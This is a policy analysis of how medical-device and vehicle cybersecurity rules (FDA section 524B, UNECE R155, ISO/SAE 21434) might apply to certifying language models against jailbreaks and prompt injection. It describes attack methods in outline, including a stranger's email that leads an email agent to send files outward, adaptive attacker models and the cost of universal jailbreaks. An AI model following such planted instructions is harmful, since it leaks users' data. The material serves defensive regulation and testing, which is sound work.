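- Vulnerability tests include feeding the device malformed or random data, scanning for known flaws, and searching the code for built-in passwords.
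- Penetration tests are trial attacks on the finished product, like the one that found the Jeep's open port.

A penetration test report should state who did the testing, how independent they were of the designers, what they covered, how long they spent, and what they found. If an outside firm did the work, the company should hand over the firm's original report, which makes it harder to send a flattering summary.

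The company does not have to fix everything the testers find, but it should explain why it is leaving a flaw in place or postponing the repair. For postponed repairs, it should list the flaws, give expected dates, and say whether devices sold in the meantime will get the update. The FDA can therefore authorise a device with known flaws, as long as the present risk is acceptable.

One example in the guidance comes close to a working definition of reasonable assurance. A company submits alarm software for a hospital's central nursing station, and reviewers notice that it lacks the encryption needed against a recently identified threat. They may ask for more test data. If the data are inadequate, the FDA would likely find the software not substantially equivalent to its predicate, and the application would fail. It would fail because the company left out a known countermeasure to a known threat,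 in a product where a false or missing alarm could hurt someone.

### R155's two approvals

One of the two examinations a carmaker must pass is a national authority's audit of its cyber security management system (CSMS), the processes it uses to manage cyber risk from a model's development until the last vehicle of that model is off the road. Britain's VCA reviews the system and interviews the people involved, and describes this as very different from conventional vehicle regulation. A company that passes receives a certificate that lasts at most three years. Under UNECE's text, the authority may recheck the company at any time and must withdraw the certificate if the company no longer meets the requirements.

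The other examination covers the vehicle type, a group of vehicles that share a designation and the essential features of their electronics and external connections. The carmaker must do an "exhaustive" risk assessment of the type and adopt "proportionate" mitigations.

Italy's Ministry of Sustainable Infrastructure and Mobility (2022) explained how it applies those two words. An exhaustive assessment has to consider every threat on the regulation's list and any other relevant threat, but the company may rate a threat "not relevant" or its risk "negligible". If a risk is negligible, the company can argue that it needs no mitigation. The company can also replace a listed mitigation with another if it justifies the choice, which leaves room for newer defences.

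The authority must refuse approval if the carmaker has not met the requirements for the vehicle type. R155 names these failures in particular:

- The carmaker did not do the exhaustive risk assessment.
- It did not protect the vehicle against the risks it identified, or its mitigations were not proportionate.
- It did not secure the parts of the vehicle that store and run aftermarket software.
- It did not test its security measures sufficiently before applying.

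The authority must also refuse approval if the company has not given it enough information to judge. Under this list, approval does not depend on whether an inspector manages to break in.

The authority may withdraw an approval if the company stops complying or if sample vehicles fail. Losing the CSMS certificate reopens the approval of every vehicle type that relied on it, so one bad audit could endanger much of a company's range. That gives carmakers a strong reason to comply, and some have dropped older models instead of upgrading them. But authorities may be reluctant to impose such a large sanction.

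### How Italy scores a car

R155 requires a test on an actual vehicle. The authority, or a testing body called a technical service, checks that a sample of the carmaker's documented security measures is in place, focusing on the high risks. In Italy, this largely means that the technical service picks some of the company's physical tests and watches them being repeated, normally with help from outside experts.

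The Italian ministry allows up to 17 days for the whole approval of a vehicle type, including two for repeating tests. The team has three members, or two if one person is qualified for two of the roles. It scores each checklist item 2, 1 or 0. The vehicle passes if the average is at least 1.7 and no item scored 0, so a ten-item checklist would need at least seven 2s. The repeated tests must also go well, so a safeguard that visibly fails can block approval.

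The score mainly measures how well the company has documented and justified its work, not how hard the car is to attack, so a pass mark of 1.7 isn't really a performance standard. The score also depends on the company's own risk assessment, because inspectors choose the tests based largely on the risks the company identified.

Countries that apply R155 recognise each other's approvals, so one lenient authority could let weak designs into many markets. To guard against this, the regulation requires each authority to upload its assessment criteria, including its "minimum performance levels", to a shared database at least 14 days before first using them to approve a vehicle, according to UNECE. Other authorities have 14 days to comment. If a disagreement persists, a UN working party agrees on a common interpretation that everyone must then follow.

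The countries are still working out how far this trust extends. In January 2023, the working party adopted a French proposal to clarify that one country may recognise another's CSMS certificate, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. To guard against companies shopping around, Italy requires applicants to declare that they have not applied for the same approval elsewhere and that no other authority has refused or withdrawn it.

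### Process duties or performance thresholds

Most of these are process duties, which require a company to take certain steps. A performance threshold instead sets a result the product must achieve, such as surviving a crash at a given speed.

The case for process duties is that security results go out of date. A car that resists every attack known in March may be vulnerable to a new one in June. The company will also usually understand its own product better than an inspector who visits for a week. A fixed test encourages companies to prepare for that test, and its results can be misleading. In prompt injection tests, Claude Fable 5.1 improved greatly against fixed attacks but hardly at all against an adaptive attacker. A process duty is also easier to enforce, because a regulator can check whether the company did a risk assessment without arguing about statistics.

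The case for thresholds is that a company can do all the paperwork and still sell an insecure product. A threshold also forces somebody to decide openly how much risk is acceptable. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) object that the main AI rules all require acceptable risk without defining it numerically. They take aviation as their model, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. The same objection applies to section 524B, since the FDA has never defined "reasonable" numerically.

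Aviation's figure, however, is based on the assumption that failures are random, whereas an attacker looks for a system's weakest part. A threshold for adversarial robustness has to account for that difference, and the recent proposals do so with mixed success.

### Certificates based on random sampling

Levy and Perl propose a two-stage certificate. A public authority first fixes the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input variations the system must handle, ε. A tester then estimates the failure rate within that range and certifies the system only if an upper bound on the estimate is at most δ.

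The estimate comes from a method called RoMA, which works roughly as follows for an image classifier. The tester takes a picture that the system classifies correctly, makes many slightly altered copies, and records the system's confidence in its leading wrong answer for each one. If those scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the tester can calculate how often an altered copy would raise confidence in a wrong answer above a set limit, even if that never happened in the sample. A companion method averages the results over many pictures and adds a margin of error. Neither method requires access to the model's internals.

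This result depends heavily on assuming a bell curve. Without that or a similar assumption, a tester has to rely on counting. To be 99% confident that the true failure rate is below p, the tester needs about n = 4.6/p independent tests without a single failure, since that is where (1 − p)^n falls to 1%. That means about 92,000 tests for a rate of 1 in 20,000, and 4.6 billion for aviation's one in a billion.

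Language models often break the assumption that scores follow a normal distribution. Levy and Perl report that the scores frequently failed the test for normality when researchers added random typing errors to text. When that happens, the formal guarantee no longer holds. The estimates can still be good. In one exhaustive check, RoMA estimated robustness at 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. But a regulator would be relying on the method's past accuracy, without the proof that was supposed to be its advantage.

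The larger problem is that the certificate does not cover attacks. Levy and Perl state that RoMA measures errors arising within the model and does not address malicious exploits. Suppose that one variation in a billion gets past a model's refusal. A tester who samples a million variations at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding one, so will almost certainly issue the certificate. An attacker who learns from each refusal might find one in an afternoon.

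Random sampling could still serve the narrower purpose of identifying models that fail even without a skilled attacker. Levy and Perl cite work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which trivial formatting changes made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time. But the proposal so far rests on a worked example about automatic braking, and nobody has used it to certify a deployed system.

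### Guarantees with a radius

Other researchers do address attackers, and try to prove that no attack can succeed if it changes the input by less than a certain amount, called the radius. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this by repeatedly deleting random parts of a prompt and combining the model's responses to what remains.

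A simplified example shows where the guarantee comes from. Take a harmful request of 100 words, and suppose that the model refuses it whenever it sees any 20 of them. An attacker changes three words. The chance that a random selection of 20 contains none of the changed words is

(80 × 79 × 78) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 51%.

Just over half of the selections therefore contain none of the attacker's changes and still lead to refusal, so a majority vote refuses whatever the three words are. If the attacker changes ten words, only about 10% of the selections contain none of the changes, and the proof no longer guarantees refusal.

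In tests on the open model Llama-3, Cheng and colleagues cut the success rate of one family of automated attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% while keeping 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests. The guarantee holds against an adaptive attacker who stays within its radius, which is more than most defences can offer. But an attacker can go outside that radius, for example by recasting a request as a scene in a novel, which changes nearly every word.

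Some guarantees also depend on assumptions about attacks that may be false. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) examines SmoothLLM, which it describes as the first defence with a formal certificate against jailbreaks. SmoothLLM alters characters in the prompt at random, and its proof assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a set number of characters have changed. In experiments, the success rate declined gradually as more characters changed, so the paper assumes only that the jailbreak fails with at least a certain probability. This is more realistic, but the probability comes from two known attack methods, and a new method could behave differently.

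*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) reports a more optimistic result, a defence that works against adaptive attacks as well as established ones. This may be right, but most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues retested had also looked excellent in their inventors' own tests, and people in the accompanying competition found 265 successful attacks against one of them. A regulator would want outsiders to attack the defence before giving the word "guaranteed" any legal weight.

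### A stated attacker with a stated budget

A more modest test would check whether a specified attacker fails. The FDA already takes this approach to one part of device security, authentication, which checks who is connecting. It defines the strength of an authentication scheme by the effort and time an intruder would need to defeat it.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) does something similar for language models. Its attacker is a novice with little or no experience in the dangerous field and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer pays a red team (people who attack a system to test it) to get around the safeguards, and plots the time they take against the number of forbidden requests they get answered. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) instead limits the attacker to a fixed number of strategies and a fixed number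 of messages for each, then estimates the probability of a jailbreak within those limits.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much money an attacker would expect to spend before finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on at least a set share of the forbidden requests in a field. It rates safeguards as weak if that amount is below $500, moderate from $500 to $5,000, and strong above $5,000.

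The figure depends a great deal on how the attacker tests candidate jailbreaks. Suppose that fully testing one candidate costs $2 and that one candidate in 1,000 works. An attacker who fully tests every candidate will spend about $2,000 on average, and the safeguards count as moderate. Another attacker might spend only $60 by first trying each candidate on a request or two for 5 cents and fully testing only the promising ones. The same safeguards then count as weak. The leaderboard reports results for both kinds of attacker. A law would have to specify which one it means, and the one who spends less seems the obvious choice.

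Some attackers can also get lucky and pay less than the average. In the example, someone who fully tests only 100 candidates, for $200, has nearly a 10% chance of finding one that works. Since people can share a universal jailbreak, only the first person to find it has to pay, and everyone else may get it free.

The test also has to be adaptive. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes a practical method in which a second language model writes a prompt, reads the reply and adjusts its next attempt. The method needs no access to the target's internals, so an outside tester could run it. But such attackers will improve and probably become cheaper to run, so a dollar threshold written into a statute would soon be too low or refer to an attacker nobody uses any more. A regulator should set the threshold in guidance that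 it can revise, as the FDA does with its technical advice.

Failing the test should carry more legal weight than passing it. If a clearly specified attacker with few resources gets through, the regulator has good evidence that the safeguards are poor and could reasonably refuse approval. An unsuccessful attack is much weaker evidence that the safeguards are good, so a law could require providers to pass the test without treating a pass as proof that they have met their duty.

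### Reasonable assurance for a language model

The FDA's nursing-station example suggests how the standard might apply. Suppose a company sells an email assistant that can read messages from strangers and send files to outside addresses. It has no detector for planted instructions and doesn't ask the user to confirm before sending a file. Prompt injection is a known threat, both safeguards are known, and the possible harm is serious. A regulator could find that this company lacks reasonable assurance without deciding what attack success rate is tolerable. If the company had used both safeguards and some attacks still got through, the finding would depend on how much harm those attacks could do and whether the company had tested for them honestly.

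The assurance would need to be specific. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, hold that a robustness claim has to identify the system, the conditions, and the criterion for success. An example that meets this standard, unlike "our model is robust", is the claim that an attacker with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios will make the email assistant leak a file in no more than two of the scenarios. Somebody else can check that claim.

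Such a claim covers a product, including its tools and safeguards, so the same model in another product would need another claim. An authority might follow R155's division by auditing the provider's processes once every few years and separately examining the products built on its models. R155 defines a vehicle type partly by its external connections, and by the same reasoning an assistant that gained access to email would count as a new type. But thousands of companies build products on a single model, and no authority could examine them all. An exemption power like the one in section 524B would have to be used much more widely for language models than for devices, so that only products that can do real damage need separate approval.

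Congress added section 524B to an existing approval system for medical devices, so the FDA had applications it could refuse. But most language model products reach the public without anyone's permission. Even a well-drafted standard, such as the general robustness requirement in Article 15 of the EU AI Act, works differently when no official must approve the product first.

### Who would do the auditing

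Two days of repeated tests might confirm that a port is closed, but an inspector would learn little about a language model in that time, given that red teams spent 1,700 hours on Anthropic's newer classifiers alone. An authority would need either staff who can attack language models or help from specialist firms, much as Italy brings in outside experts. Italy's own cybersecurity inspectors need five years in a technical service and at least 40 hours of training on R155 and the related industry standard. Few people have comparable experience in attacking language models, and many of them presumably work for the companies an authority would want to inspect.

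Auditors also need access, and Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three kinds. Black-box access lets the auditor only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access covers the model's internal numbers, and "outside-the-box" access covers documents, code and the developer's own test results. Black-box access is enough to run an adaptive attack, but an auditor would need the documents to find out whether the provider had already discovered a weakness and done nothing.

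Their study offers a checklist of 44 requirements for such audits, drawn from 74 publications and a survey of 128 practitioners. The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81% of their ratings, which shows that people in the field find the list sensible. They also added a requirement about outside components, which matters to any company that builds on someone else's model. Nobody has yet tried the checklist in a real audit, so it is unknown whether it produces good ones.

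R155's database of assessment criteria would be worth copying, but the attacks themselves would have to be left out. Testing bodies could publish the attacker's budget, the setting and the pass mark, so that a provider couldn't look for the easiest examiner. If they also published the attacks, a provider could train its model to resist those particular attacks, and criminals could use them.

### Approving a model that keeps changing

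Carmakers must notify the authority of any modification that affects a vehicle's cybersecurity performance or the documents behind its approval. The authority then either accepts the change under the existing approval or orders further assessment. In Italy, the ministry expects to take about a month to respond to a substantial change in a carmaker's CSMS. A language model provider may adjust a filter several times in that period, sometimes to stop an ongoing attack. Requiring it to wait for a response would leave users less safe.

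The FDA's way of sorting changes would mislead a regulator of language models. The FDA gives new connections and changes to encryption as examples of changes that may affect cybersecurity. Its examples of changes that are unlikely to affect it include a change to an algorithm that leaves the software's structure and connectivity alone. That is sensible for an infusion pump. But retraining a language model also fits that description, and it can change how the model responds to every attack. A regulator also can't assume that a new version is at least as robust as the last. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an Italian study of three Anthropic models, found that robustness does not improve steadily from version to version.

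The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which covers medical devices that contain AI, offers a better model. As the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains, the company lists the updates it expects to make and the methods and acceptance criteria it will use to test them, and the FDA reviews this plan together with the device. The company may then make those updates without a new application, so long as it follows the plan exactly. If an update is not on the list or fails the criteria, the company has to apply again.

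A provider's plan could cover retraining on new examples of attacks, changes to filters, and tighter limits on what an agent may do. After each retraining, the provider would run an agreed adaptive attack and release the new version only if it did no worse than the old one. Giving the model a new tool, such as access to bank accounts, would fall outside the plan. The plan would need some flexibility for emergencies, since a filter that stops a live attack may be worth installing before the tests are complete.

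A plan like this deals with changes to the product, but even an unchanged model can become easier to break when somebody invents a better attack. Owotogbe and colleagues warn that robustness evidence can go out of date after deployment. R155 allows three years for a CSMS certificate, which may be reasonable for an audit of a company's processes. For a test result against a named attacker, a validity period of a few months would be closer to the pace at which attacks have improved.

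## Threat modelling and risk assessment

Italy's inspectors mainly test the risks a carmaker has identified, so they will probably not test a threat it overlooked. This makes the threat model important, which documents what a company is protecting, who might attack it, by what routes, and what counters each route. In the risk assessment that follows, the company rates each threat to decide which ones need more protection.

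Listing threats works about as well for language models as for medical pumps and cars, but rating them works much less well. This is because the usual rating scales depend on a product having a known purpose and an attack taking a fairly stable amount of effort.

### What the FDA expects in a threat model

The FDA wants a threat model to cover the whole system around a device, including the hospital network, other connected devices and the servers that send updates. The manufacturer should also state its assumptions. The guidance gives the example that hospital networks are "inherently hostile", so a manufacturer should assume that an adversary controls the network and can alter, drop or replay messages. On that assumption, Hospira could not have defended its pump's open port by pointing to the hospital's firewall.

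The threat model should also cover every stage of the device's life, including the supply chain, manufacture, installation, updates and disposal. A traditional safety assessment might miss, for example, that a discarded pump still holds the password to a hospital's network.

Reviewers should be able to trace each threat to a control and each control to a test. Suppose an attacker could record a command telling a pump to deliver two units of a drug and replay it later. The control might be a serial number in each command, which the pump accepts only once. The test would be to send the same recorded command twice and check that the pump ignores the second. Tracing these links makes it easy to see when a threat has no control or a control has no test.

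The FDA lets companies choose their threat modelling method but wants them to explain the choice. It also paid for a handbook, the *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021), by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and MDIC, an industry consortium. The handbook uses four questions from the security consultant Adam Shostack: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did a good job.

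To answer the first question, the team draws a diagram of the system. The playbook's main example is a fictional ankle monitor that sends readings through a patient's phone to a cloud service. Its diagram includes the phone's app store and the doctor's computer, although the manufacturer controls neither. The team then draws trust boundaries between parts of the system that it trusts to different degrees, and looks for threats wherever data crosses a boundary. MITRE and MDIC warn that attackers may take paths the diagram doesn't show. For example, someone might plug a keyboard into a device and bypass the login that protects remote access.

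### Why the FDA rates exploitability instead of probability

A safety engineer can often estimate risk by counting past failures. If a pump's motor failed in 3 of every 10,000 units last year, it will probably fail about as often this year. The FDA holds that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling. A pump that nobody has attacked in ten years has a historical attack rate of zero, but that rate doesn't predict how often people will attack it after someone publishes a working method.

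The FDA asks companies to do a security risk assessment alongside the ordinary safety one, and to rate how exploitable each flaw is. Before selling a device, a company can either assume the worst case or justify a lower rating that will hold for the device's whole life. A lower rating is hard to defend if a penetration tester has already exploited the flaw, because the FDA expects attackers to get better at exploiting it over time.

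FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) explains how to combine exploitability with the severity of harm. For exploitability, it suggests a scoring system such as CVSS, the scale on which Hospira's open port scored 10.0. CVSS takes into account whether the attacker must be physically present, needs an account, or depends on a user doing something. For severity, the guidance offers five levels:

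- **Negligible:** inconvenience or temporary discomfort.
- **Minor:** temporary injury that needs no professional treatment.
- **Serious:** injury that needs professional treatment.
- **Critical:** permanent impairment or life-threatening injury.
- **Catastrophic:** death.

The company places each vulnerability on a grid of exploitability against severity. An easy attack that could kill is clearly an uncontrolled risk, and a difficult one that could cause brief discomfort is clearly controlled. The FDA acknowledges that cases in between may be less clear, but it still wants each one classified as controlled or uncontrolled. The company sets the dividing line itself through a documented process. If it classifies a risk as uncontrolled, it faces deadlines for warning customers and fixing the flaw.

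One example in the FDA's guidance is a database flaw that lets an intruder read patients' health information but not change it. The manufacturer judges the risk controlled because the guidance counts only physical injury or damage to health as patient harm. This definition makes sense for an agency concerned with device safety, since other laws protect medical privacy. But a legislator who copied it into a rule for language models would exclude most of the harm that a hijacked email assistant could do.

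### The threat list in R155's Annex 5

R155 relies less on the manufacturer to think of threats. Its Annex 5 lists 30 kinds of threat with 67 examples, covering areas such as a car's communications, its update procedures and the carmaker's servers. The carmaker's exhaustive risk assessment has to cover this list, and under UNECE's text, omitting a risk related to a listed threat is itself a ground for refusing approval.

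The annex also matches the threats with mitigations, as in these examples:

| Threat | Matching mitigation |
|---|---|
| The vehicle accepts information from an untrusted source | Check that each message is authentic and unaltered |
| Someone floods the vehicle with junk data | Detect the attack and recover from it |
| Someone tricks an owner or mechanic into enabling an attack | Give each role only the access it needs |
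| Unneeded internet ports are open | Follow best practice in development and system design |

The open port is the Jeep's flaw. An engineer working through the list would have had to consider it, but the matching mitigation gives little help. The check on messages is much more useful, because it is specific enough for an engineer to build and an inspector to test.

### How ISO/SAE 21434 rates an attack

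R155 requires a risk assessment but does not set a rating scale. Carmakers widely use ISO/SAE 21434, an international engineering standard. Breier and Hou (2026) describe how it works in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*. A team lists the assets worth protecting and the damage an attack on each could cause. It rates that damage as negligible, moderate, major or severe, considering safety, financial, operational and privacy harm. It then works out the routes an attacker could take and rates the feasibility of each as very low, low, medium or high. If several routes lead to the same result, the team normally uses the rating of the easiest one.

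The standard offers three example methods for rating feasibility. The simplest looks only at how close the attacker must get, so an attack over a network rates high and one that needs physical access rates very low. Another uses part of CVSS. The most detailed method adds up points for the effort an attack takes:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; a month 4; six months 17; longer 19 |
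| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

A low total means an easy attack. Up to 13 points gives high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The team then combines feasibility with impact to get a risk value from 1 to 5. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) and *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) draw on the standard's example matrix, which has these values for the upper three levels of impact:

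| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

These numbers are less objective than they look. Breier and Hou rate an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a chip while it checks its software. The first person to develop the attack scores 27 points, so feasibility is very low. Once the method is public, someone with their own copy of the part scores 11 (high feasibility). A workshop employee scores 15 (medium), and a thief who has to remove the part and put it back unnoticed scores 21 (low). If the impact is major, the risk value for the same chip can be anything from 1 to 4, depending on the attacker.

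Breier and Hou propose rating such an attack as if the method were already public, unless evidence shows that each new attacker would have to repeat the hard work. They also give a product no credit for resisting an attack until the company has evidence that it does.

### The method applied to an insulin pump

ISO/SAE 21434 covers vehicles, but its steps also suit a medical device. Suppose an insulin pump takes commands by short-range radio from the patient's remote control but does not check who sent them. The ratings below are illustrative.

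1. **Asset:** the correct dose of insulin.
2. **Impact:** an overdose could kill the patient, so the impact is severe (catastrophic on the FDA's scale).
3. **Threat:** someone other than the patient sends a dose command.
4. **Route:** the attacker buys a pump of the same model, works out its radio commands, gets within range of the patient and sends one.
5. **Feasibility:** an expert who needs up to six months to work out the commands scores 31 points, or very low feasibility. After publication, a proficient follower scores 12, or high.
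6. **Risk:** the value is 2 before publication and 5 after. On the FDA's worst-case assumption, the company should plan for 5, and the risk is uncontrolled.
7. **Treatment:** the company gives the pump and remote a shared secret key, and the pump rejects any command without a valid code made with that key.

If breaking this protection would take several experts more than six months, the expertise and time alone add up to 27 points. Feasibility is then very low, and the risk value falls to 2. The company can test the protection by sending the pump forged, altered and replayed commands. If the pump rejects them all, the company could reasonably call the remaining risk controlled.

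### The same steps for an agent that handles email

Suppose an assistant reads a user's email, opens files and sends messages. It has a detector for planted instructions, and its provider has trained it to resist them.

1. **Asset:** the user's messages and files, and the ability to write in the user's name.
2. **Impact:** this has no clear value. The leaked file might be a holiday itinerary, a company's unpublished accounts, or the address of someone hiding from a violent partner.
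3. **Threat:** a stranger's email gets the agent to send a file to an outside address.
4. **Route:** the attacker sends the email, the user asks for a summary of the inbox, and the agent follows the planted instruction.
5. **Feasibility:** an expert who spends up to a month developing the attack with specialised tools scores 14 points, just inside medium. Someone who copies a published attack scores 0.
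6. **Risk:** with a published attack, the value is 3, 4 or 5, depending on whether the impact is moderate, major or severe.
7. **Treatment:** the provider can make the attack harder, or the deployer can limit what the agent may do.

The points for the pump (before it gets the key) and the agent compare as follows:

| Factor | Pump, first attacker | Pump, published method | Agent, first attacker | Agent, published method |
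|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 17 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **31 (very low)** | **12 (high)** | **14 (medium)** | **0 (high)** |

The asset, threat, route and window of opportunity are as clear for the agent as for the pump. The window is unlimited because anyone can send an email. The attacker can also practise on the same product, much as a car hacker can practise on a second-hand part.

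Elapsed time is much harder to score. The UK AI Security Institute's rise from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours adds no points, because anything up to a day scores 0. The 1,700 hours of unsuccessful attacks on Anthropic's newer classifiers would take one person working full time about ten months, which scores 19 points. Fifty people could put in the same hours in under a week, which scores 1. Hardware attackers can share work too, but language model attackers can run many copies of an automated attack at once.

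The scale also has no factor for how reliably an attack works. For unreliable hardware attacks, Breier and Hou count the repeated attempts as elapsed time. If a planted instruction works in 1% of independent attempts, an attacker will probably succeed within 200, and could easily make that many in a day. Elapsed time would then score 0, the same as for an agent that always obeys the instruction. That score is roughly right if nothing limits the number of attempts. To raise it, the provider would have to slow the attacker down, for example by blocking accounts after repeated failures.

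The standard's simpler methods don't solve the problem. If only distance counts, every attack by email rates high, whatever the safeguards. The CVSS method calculates exploitability as

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U,

where the letters stand for the attacker's distance, the complexity of the attack, the privileges it needs, and whether a user has to do something. If the analyst treats the email attack as simple and sees no user involvement, E is 3.89, the maximum. If the analyst calls it complex because it often fails, and counts the user's request for a summary as involvement, E is about 1.6. Either reading is defensible.

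Limiting what the agent can do avoids most of this uncertainty. Suppose a dental practice uses the agent only to answer requests for appointments. Ordinary software lets it see free slots and reply with a time, but not open patient records or other files. A planted instruction might cause some false bookings or a rude reply, which is a moderate impact. Even if the attack always works, the risk value is 3. For an agent that could do severe harm, the provider would have to show that an attack scores at least 20 points to get the same value, and keep the score that high as new attacks appear.

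### Assuming that outside content is hostile

The FDA's assumption about hospital networks carries over well to language models, where the equivalent is to assume that an attacker wrote every web page, email and document from outside sources that the model reads. A provider could not then excuse a leak by arguing that most emails are harmless. Inspectors could also check whether the design follows from the assumption by looking at what the agent can do after reading a stranger's message.

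Authenticating the sender, the usual remedy, only partly works for language models. A pump can reject any command that lacks a valid code, because only the patient's remote should be sending commands. An email assistant, however, has to read messages from strangers. Checking the sender would stop an attacker from posing as the user's boss, but an authentic message can still contain a planted instruction.

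Trust boundaries also need adjusting for language models. In the playbook's diagrams, a team can separate trusted from untrusted parts and put a control between them. The team can't rely on such a boundary inside a language model, so it would have to draw the boundary around the whole model and treat its output as untrusted once it has read a stranger's email. This suggests putting controls on the model's actions, such as asking the user to approve a new email recipient.

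Traceability is weaker for language models. A team can link the threat of planted instructions to a detector, and the detector to a test. But unlike the pump's test, which has a definite result, the detector's test gives a success rate that may change with the next attacker. In *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies*, Chase, Christey Coley and colleagues (2026) warn device makers that they cannot be completely confident a fix to an AI component will work every time. A limit on the model's permissions avoids this problem.

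### A product without a single intended use

The FDA reviews a device for a stated use and for misuse that the company could reasonably foresee, which is why the severity of an insulin overdose is easy to rate. A general-purpose model may help one customer write birthday cards and another manage payments, and its provider won't know about most of these uses in advance.

If a provider assumed the worst use, as the FDA advises for uncertain hospital networks, it would rate nearly every threat as severe, because somebody could connect almost any capable model to something dangerous. The ratings would then no longer help anyone set priorities. If the provider assumed typical use instead, it would overlook the customers with the most to lose.

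It would make more sense to divide the work. The provider could describe how attacks on the model work and how the model performed against a specified attacker, and the deployer could rate the harm in its own product. R155 similarly requires a carmaker to identify and manage the risks that come from its parts suppliers. But a carmaker can usually demand information from a supplier, while a dental practice has little power over a large AI company, so a law would probably have to require the provider to hand the information over.

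The provider would still need its own threat model for jailbreaks, since some harms don't depend on a deployer's product. Step-by-step help with a biological weapon is dangerous whichever chatbot gives it. In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, and the car rules offer a partial precedent for this. Breier and Hou point out that analysts easily overlook owners who attack their own cars, because the standard rates harm to road users and the owner seems to be the only one at risk. But an owner who disables a speed limiter endangers other people, and has unlimited time with the car. A chatbot's user can also endanger other people, and has unlimited time to try unless the provider closes the account.

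### When an attack becomes easy overnight

A jailbreak becomes easy to repeat even sooner after publication than a hardware attack does, because a follower only has to copy text. Breier and Hou's rule of rating an attack by how easily a follower can repeat it would therefore suit language models, though it would put most known attacks in the high category. A provider could argue for a lower rating by showing that it quickly detects and blocks copies of published attacks, an option carmakers rarely have with hardware.

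Their rule against giving credit without evidence also applies to language models. They do not accept a description of a countermeasure as evidence of its strength, and they cite a protection against fault injection that failed against a laser. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had seemed just as convincing from their descriptions.

Breier and Hou want reviewable test results, the most demanding kind of evidence, when an attack has major or severe impact and its effects could spread beyond the unit under attack. This can happen when a whole fleet shares a secret key. A model shared by thousands of products is similar, because a malicious instruction that works in one product may work in others. By this reasoning, a provider of a widely used model should have to produce results from adaptive attacks, while a small deployer with a tightly restricted agent could often rely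 on documents.

A written assessment also needs conditions for reopening it. For cars, Breier and Hou suggest reopening it after a change in the design, a change in the assumed attackers, the discovery of a new sensitive asset, or a published attack on the same family of components. For a language model, retraining or adding a tool would count as a change in the design, and a successful attack on a closely related model would also be a reason to reopen the assessment. People share new jailbreaks every day, too often to reopen the assessment for each one, so the rule should probably cover only attacks that defeat a safeguard the assessment relies on.

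### Candidates for an AI version of Annex 5

Three existing catalogues could supply a list of threats to language models. One is a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency. It classifies attacks by the stage of a model's life and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, and it distinguishes attacks by the user from instructions planted in outside content. It would be a good source of definitions for a law, but because it is a reference work, it would be awkward to use as a checklist for a particular product.

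ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, groups them by the attacker's goal at each stage of an attack and includes case studies. Chase and colleagues refer device makers to it for threats specific to AI. A team could use it to check its threat model for obvious gaps. But many techniques in such a catalogue will be irrelevant to any one product, and requiring teams to respond to every entry would produce a lot of paperwork.

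The security organisation OWASP publishes a list of ten risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition begins with prompt injection and also covers leaks of sensitive information, tampering with training data, and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools or permissions than it needs. Each entry includes suggested countermeasures, so the list is the closest of the three to Annex 5. R155 already refers carmakers to OWASP for examples of security controls. Ten entries are few enough for every company to address, but the list focuses on applications and would need additions to cover dangerous uses of the model itself.

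None of the three can supply a mitigation for prompt injection as firm as Annex 5's check on messages. The annex's closest match to prompt injection is probably its entry on tricking an owner or mechanic, since both attacks work through someone or something with legitimate access. The mitigation for that entry is to limit what each role can do, which is also the best-supported advice for AI agents.

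Any fixed list of threats will become outdated. Between the 2023 and 2025 editions of its list, OWASP dropped model theft as a separate entry and added leaks of system prompts, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. R155 helps by requiring companies to consider threats beyond its list, but a company may still assess only the listed threats, and an inspector short of time may accept that.

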